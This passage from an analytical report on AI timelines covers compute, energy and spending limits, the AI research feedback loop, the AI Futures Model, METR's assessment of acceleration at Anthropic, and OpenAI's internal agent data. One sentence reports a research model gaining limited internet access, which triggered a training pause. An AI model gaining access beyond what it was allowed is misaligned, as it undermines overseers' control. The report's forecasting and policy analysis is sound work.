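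The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says that grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are already limiting data centres (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

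The IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for three quarters of the increase. This is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in computing power from AI chips, which is 3.3 times a year. If AI facilities used only 50 terawatt-hours in 2025, they would use about 436 in 2030, nearly nine times as much. Five years of growth at the recent rate would multiply computing power by about 390, so each unit of electricity would have to support 45 times as much computing. Efficiency would have to more than double every year, and chips have improved much more slowly than that. A higher starting figure would widen the gap. Either the IEA's projection is far too low or the growth of AI computing will slow well before 2030.

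Money would run out at about the same time. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. If spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would reach $2.4 trillion in 2028 and nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces in a year. The AI build-out has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, pay for most of what these companies spend. Spending could stay on trend until 2030 only if AI produced far more income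 than it does now.

Data is the hardest limit to quantify because hardly anyone outside the AI companies knows what they spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views. One is that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and better practice problems, so progress could stall when good data runs out. The other is that most new algorithms let models learn more from the same data, so data won't be the bottleneck. AI systems can also generate their own practice problems wherever a program can check the answers. A data shortage therefore seems more likely to slow progress in work that needs human judgement than in coding or mathematics.

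Of the four, electricity and money look likeliest to bind before 2030, and both would act by slowing the growth of compute.

### How much slower progress would be

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule for this. They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that the growth of algorithmic efficiency depends only on how fast compute for experiments grows. Time horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together, these give

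growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves on a log scale, from 4.5 times a year to about 2.1 (the square root of 4.5), a horizon that was doubling every four months would double every eight.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms are nearly constant within each family, so differences in the time horizon should come from compute alone. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, which supports the rule, but the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard the test as decisive.

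They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend implies. Those dates are now too late, because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling they assumed. But a slowdown should still delay the most distant milestones most.

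The model's weak point is its assumption that research staff, human or artificial, make no difference to progress, which rules out AI speeding up research. METR, as quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. A strictly proportional rule cannot easily explain the acceleration unless compute for experiments suddenly grew much faster. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest a milder slowdown, since better methods alone would sustain a little over half the recent pace.

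### When AI does the research

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the companies that build them, so better AI can speed up AI research. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much each improvement accelerates research and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find.

Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its AI software in 12 months, and each further doubling takes twice as much work as the last. Its chips and human staff stay the same. The rows below differ only in how much each doubling speeds up research.

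| Research speeds up by | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

In the first row, AI speeds up research with each doubling, but progress still slows because the work each doubling takes grows faster than the speed of research. In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 60 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means infinite progress within five years, which people call an intelligence explosion.

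Something would stop it, and the first obstacle might be the time each cycle takes. If training and testing a new system takes at least three months, growth in the last row stops accelerating after seven doublings and continues at a steady one doubling every three months, which is still extremely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows more generally that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time per cycle rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without shooting up in this way.

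Cunningham and colleagues estimate which row real companies are in. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and reason as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has grown in proportion to effort.
2. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's index score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, which is about 15% per point.

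When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI to software engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is a gain of about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. On average, then, the loop has been too weak to sustain itself.

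But that conclusion is fragile. If algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as one estimate in their paper suggests, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% and the loop has already passed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In METR's July 2026 note on the paper, two of its authors say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

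Progress could also still be fast if the threshold isn't met. The threshold is the condition for progress to accelerate without outside inputs such as more chips and staff, and companies are still adding both very quickly.

Tom Davidson, who has modelled this loop for several years, divides it into three stages. A higher index score gives more AI research labour, more labour gives more total research effort, and more effort gives a higher score. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reassessed these stages after METR found faster progress at Anthropic. The first looked much stronger than he had thought. The second had held through a roughly twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute for experiments, which he says refutes the strongest claims about bottlenecks but doesn't rule out bottlenecks later. The third looked slightly stronger, because some recent gains came from progress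 getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but his view on whether an intelligence explosion would follow has changed less, and he calls that outcome far from inevitable.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built the most detailed public model for forecasting dates from this loop. The model starts from projections of companies' chips and staff, then adds AI's contribution to coding and to research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run. Together these set the pace of software progress. That progress raises effective compute, which makes the AI better at coding and research. The simulation repeats this cycle and records when AI reaches each milestone. Each forecaster in the group chooses their own ranges for the inputs and so gets a different spread of dates.

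The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that codes well enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It is hard to estimate how much effective compute this would take. At first the group based its estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as compute increases.

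In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred anchor. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo guessed a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

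The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI raised engineers' productivity in August. Kokotajlo treats a factor of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from it moves the date to spring 2030. The date becomes May 2027 if the forecast starts from the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported and uses the faster doubling time of 3.5 months that their surveys suggest.

The group also used AI companies' revenue as an anchor, and was encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. That is fairly weak confirmation, since Kokotajlo supplied the guesses for all of them. His colleagues used the same model and much of the same evidence, and their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder were still far apart:

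| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they interpret METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic as meaning that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of their August model forecasts, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

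All of them now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

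They checked the new forecast in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
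| Davidson's simple model of the loop | some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of uplift | mid-2028 |

Davidson's model addresses a narrower question than the others. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the loop, and he is uncertain whether it can.

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on information from a single company, Anthropic. The model in the first row also assigned a probability of under 4% to what happened, so the few simulations that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons, and the group has not settled on what the model got wrong. I would put more weight on the direction of the change than on the month, because one report moved the forecast by a year or more, and METR's range for the speed-up is wide enough for the forecast to move again in either direction.

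Simpler models also give later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* was published in February 2026, before most of this evidence. It assumes that software must improve by a factor of about 4.5 to 67 for AI to go from automating 50% of research tasks to 73%, a range described in the note as an educated guess. At the fivefold yearly improvement it also assumes, that step would take between 11 months and 2.6 years.

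### Naam's case against a runaway loop

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) makes the most thorough case against runaway AI progress. Ramez Naam, a writer known for early forecasts of cheap solar power and batteries, expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology but denies that this will lead to an intelligence explosion.

His argument starts from the difference between benchmarks and research. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks, but OpenAI's data show that it can automate only short pieces of the research process. Impressive figures for AI's contribution also overstate actual progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024, while technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

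Naam also argues that ideas get harder to find, as they have in most industries, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more compute and money. AI companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In September he also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. From all this he concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures of 9% and 15% put the shortfall at less than a factor of two. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each thinks AI speeds up research. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop five to ten times too weak would mean AI had raised research effort by only 30% to 60% over those 16 index points, instead of fourfold.

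According to Smith's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the high ones to people. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents to a problem will produce more repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Naam makes a similar point about large teams of agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026).

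The replies weaken some parts of this case more than others. METR's November estimate contradicts the claim that nothing is accelerating, at least at Anthropic, and Garicano and Imas also accept that progress has sped up. Davidson's point about the second stage of the loop counts against the claim that compute shortages already cancel out the benefit of AI labour.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, bases his argument on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel says that AI research requires the same strengths, persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that its results are just as easy to check. The analogy seems right for small experiments but is weaker for large ones, because checking a proof takes little effort, whereas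 finding out whether an algorithm works at full scale can require an expensive training run. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Diminishing returns are the strongest part of Naam's case. Everyone in the debate accepts them, and every model of the loop includes them. The dispute is over whether AI's contribution grows quickly enough to outpace them, and there isn't yet enough public data to settle it. Smith doubts that the answer matters much for safety, since AI may soon far exceed human ability in most areas with or without an explosion. But whether that takes two years or ten still matters a great deal for planning.

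### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also slow AI deliberately. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August 2026. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The two pauses totalled less than a month, which is negligible beside forecasts that span years, but they show that a leading company will stop training when something goes wrong.

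Broader proposals could have larger effects. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

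The 90-day waiting period would change the forecasts the most. It is a modest delay while each generation of AI takes a year to build. If generations began to arrive every few weeks, the wait would become the main limit on the speed of progress, and it would rule out an explosion in which the time per generation shrinks towards zero. The waiting period works only if every leading developer observes it.

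Limiting compute slows AI progress less than the size of the cut suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, so taking away three quarters of a company's research compute only halves its pace. The model also assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a company restricted to a quarter of its chips would be back to its original amount within a year. Without restraint, the model's AI takes about 15 months to get halfway from Automated Coder to TED-AI and about three more to get the rest of the way, so negotiators who wait for the halfway point have only about three months left.

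Many forecasters state their dates on the condition that nobody deliberately slows down. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted that rule in August, after finding that only some of its members had been assuming this. Forecasters set the condition partly because the technical question is easier to study than the politics, and partly because a forecast can change the outcome, since an alarming date makes a slowdown more likely. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast with a call to pause or pace development, so they hope the forecast won't come true.

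A government therefore can't use "SAR in 2027" without adjusting for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose it accepts a 60% chance of SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, thinks a serious slowdown would cut this to 10%, and sees a 30% chance of such a slowdown. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. For the United States, the 30% is partly a prediction of its own policy.

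## Evidence from inside AI companies and from real work

The AI Futures Project moved its SAR forecast to 2027 largely because of METR's report on one company, Anthropic. Thirteen days after that report, OpenAI published figures on how well AI agents do the tasks its own researchers give them. Naam used these figures to argue that the agents are reliable only on jobs that take a person about ten minutes. Both sets of evidence come from AI at work in late 2026, but METR's report suggests that progress has doubled in speed, while Naam's reading of OpenAI's figures suggests that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

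### What METR had access to

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes, also lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models.

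Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing but not what that evidence shows.

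The hidden evidence would not necessarily settle the matter. METR warns that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

### How METR arrived at a doubling

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen about 29 points a year since October 2025. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. METR's overall judgement has a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times.

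Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The choice of models makes a large difference. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

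Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, when the company introduced its Mythos models, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, but there could still have been both a jump and a faster rate afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

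This is an informal fit to a handful of points, but the distinction between a one-time jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasting because only the steeper slope would keep adding to growth in later years. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the coming year would bring about 25 points on dprkay's version and 29 on METR's. The acceleration on dprkay's more cautious version is therefore still about 70% of that on METR's.

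METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors more important in late 2025. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives an AI research acceleration of about 1.7, the figure that the AI Futures Project used. The same calculation on the all-developer estimate gives only 1.3. Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

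### What Anthropic says about its own pace

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

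In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

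Anthropic then wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that observed progress had already passed the threshold.

Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can currently measure whether the true figure is above or below 2. Whoever applies a rule that takes effect at exactly 2 must therefore rely largely on judgement. Anthropic also has motives to estimate high, because investors like fast progress, and to estimate low, because safety rules become more demanding as progress speeds up. For that reason, METR's outside estimate is more valuable than the company's own, despite the redactions.

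### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace means speeding up researchers by far more than two. The argument has three steps:

1. If training compute grows as before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. When algorithms normally account for a share s of the growth, doubling the total means improving them 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is 2.5 times for a share of two thirds and 3 times for a half. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for causes other than AI.
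2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With compute unchanged, 2 to 3 times the pace takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about 10.

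A speed-up of 10 means that each researcher does ten days of work in one calendar day. Cotra calls the number very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The second step is the most fragile because its result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, the implied labour speed-up is 6.3 times with equal weights (0.5 for labour), 3.7 times if labour's weight is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3. Nobody has published data good enough to choose between these weights.

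The staff's own figure is weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its small sample, coarse answer options and wording (METR, 2026). METR's research has also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

More direct measures of the speed-up also have faults. Kwa (2026), writing for METR in a personal capacity, starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. As a rough illustration, if coding has a weight of one third in research output and nothing else changes, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^(1/3), which is 2. If half the new lines were padding, output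 would be multiplied by only about 1.6.

Controlled trials, by contrast, probably understate how much AI speeds up work. In METR's trials, developers submit tasks and a random draw decides which ones they may do with AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trials therefore miss many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the speed-up it measured is probably a lower limit.

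All three of Cotra's steps concern the past year. Cotra then extrapolates to the next year, assuming by default that researchers will keep speeding up as AI improves. If that speedup compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". But the third step, in which ideas get harder to find, works against compounding, and one year of data from one company can't show which effect will be larger. Mowshowitz accepts METR's finding, yet in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as a baseline.

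### How agents do on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about its own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the company's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

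OpenAI measures task length differently from METR, which gives every system the same fixed tasks. OpenAI takes the tasks that researchers give their agents, groups them by how long a person would probably need, and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded at each one. It leaves out tasks the classifier could not judge.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. Over the latest six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI nonetheless said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

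The November sequel is OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Success rates differ greatly between the two kinds of work at the same company, at 25% and 79%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, tasks would have to be 57 times shorter to raise the rate that much. An average horizon for "AI research" therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers hand over.

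Google's conclusion is more cautious. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on the model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though AI is automating some components while people remain involved. Together with METR's lower estimate for all developers, this suggests that a government shouldn't assume the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's pace. But end-to-end acceleration is a demanding standard, and a company could fall short of it even if its engineers were working much faster.

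OpenAI's September data also include a small natural experiment in slowing research. In August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one class of model mostly moved the work to other models, so a government that wanted to slow research as a whole would probably have to limit total compute.

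### Testing Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam checks what benchmark trends imply against internal data from OpenAI and Google. He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success and compares it with the horizon the company observed in its own work. By his calculation, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the observed one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

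Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 and 177, based on the best system available on 1 September, which had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. But these ratios compare one company's everyday work with what may be another company's best model. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they use the same model on both sides. The fourfold difference between 133 and 33 equals two doublings, or about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months.

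Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people can explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in these figures. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

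Tasks that no agent could complete are a more serious problem for the comparison. A benchmark designer tries to include only solvable tasks, but a researcher may ask for something that turns out to be impossible, or describe it too vaguely. Naam lists this among the objections he has received. Such tasks have a surprisingly large effect at 80% success. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on solvable tasks, with a slope of 0.6, and a fixed share of all tasks fails regardless of length.

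| Share of tasks that always fail | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 71 minutes |
| 10% | 22 minutes |
| 15% | 7 minutes |
| 20% | Success never reaches 80% |

Naam's headline figure is sensitive to the share of hopeless requests. If 15% of requests were hopeless, the measured 80% horizon would be a tenth of its true value, and a true gap of about 3 would appear as 33.

However, a gap remains at 50% success, where hopeless tasks matter much less. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, their 50% horizon is roughly two hours. METR's updated horizon for recent systems is about 40 hours, so if it uses METR's usual 50% standard, the gap is a factor of 20. A 15% share of hopeless tasks would cut the 50% horizon by only 45%. Allowing for that and for the largest timing error still leaves a gap of about a factor of 5.

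Much of the rest probably comes from how success is defined. METR (2025) gave real software issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the projects' own automatic tests on 38% of them. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, and none was good enough to merge without further work. That model is nearly two years old, and its successors are far better, but the experiment shows that code can pass automatic tests and still need changes before a colleague would accept it. Consistency also matters. Scores on Humanity's First Exam fell by more than ten points for the best models when they had to be right every time, so a benchmark that gives full credit for a single success will overstate how much work people can safely leave to an agent.

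Naam's most important claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario would predict. A widening gap would mean that benchmark trends don't carry over to real work, whereas a constant gap would only delay the effects of AI by a fixed time. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 20 months.

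Four months is too short to tell, because the trend predicts only about one doubling in that time, and a few requests that agents have no chance of completing can shift the 80% horizon by more than that. OpenAI also reports that researchers are delegating higher-level and longer work as agents improve. If the tasks within each time range are also getting harder, success rates will understate the improvement. OpenAI could check this by giving its newest agents a fixed sample of tasks from January.

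### Effects in the wider economy

AI's effects on the whole economy are still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Counting the accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.6% comes from AI spending and rising share prices, so it would have appeared even if the new data centres had not yet made anyone more productive.

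Sales are a better sign of whether AI is useful, since customers can stop paying. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If neither rate changes, their combined growth is 4.2-fold when Anthropic has a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold when it has half. Todd points out that the total will keep accelerating only if Anthropic sustains its pace once it accounts for the larger share.

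Revenue can also grow very fast for years while remaining a small part of the economy, so Todd's figures and Furman's are compatible. Both measure how quickly firms have adopted AI, not how capable the systems are, so they are mainly relevant to AI's economic and military effects.

### Fast research with unreliable agents

An agent that fails half the time can still speed up research a great deal if failures are quick to detect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks that would each take a researcher 180 minutes. If giving the instructions and checking the result takes 10 minutes, and the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time is 10 + 0.54 × 180, or 107 minutes, so the work goes 1.7 times as fast. If instructions and checking take an hour, the speed-up is only 1.15 times, and beyond 83 minutes, using the agent takes longer than doing the task without it. An agent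 with this success rate therefore helps much more when a test can check its work than when an expert needs an hour or more to judge it.

Training adds to this difference. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

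These findings are easiest to reconcile if checkable work is speeding up sharply while messy work lags behind. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, whereas Naam's horizons cover whatever researchers ask for. This explanation fits Cotra's figure of 10 less well. Suppose that 60% of research work is checkable and becomes ten times as fast, while the other 40% doesn't change. The total speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even if the checkable part took no time at all, a total speed-up of 10 would require the unchanged part to be at most a tenth of the work.

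If we run Cotra's first two steps in reverse, a labour speed-up of 2.2 makes overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is around the bottom of METR's range and a little below its estimate for all developers. So if OpenAI's data also apply to Anthropic, a full doubling caused mostly by AI is hard to explain. Anthropic's unreleased models may be much better at messy work than OpenAI's agents, or its researchers may have reorganised their work around what agents do well. The redacted evidence might show which explanation is right, and a government that could demand it would learn more from it than from another benchmark.

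METR's assessment is the more informative of the two for 2027. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes, and companies already have models that the public will see only later. A planner should therefore expect large gains in 2027 in coding, mathematics and other work that can be checked, including the parts of cybersecurity where an attack visibly succeeds or fails. The assessment is much weaker evidence about 2029, because it covers one company over one year.

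Data from real work are more useful for estimating when organisations will be able to leave whole jobs to AI, but how fast the horizon on such work grows is still unknown. If an 80% horizon of 12 minutes in autumn 2026 doubled every four months, it would reach a full working day in mid-2028. Doubling every eight months would take until spring 2030, and doubling every year would take until early 2032. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Even at the fastest of these rates, its agents would by then be reliable only on tasks of up to just under four hours, so their supervisors would still have a lot of work.

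## Probabilities from expert panels, forecasters and AI systems

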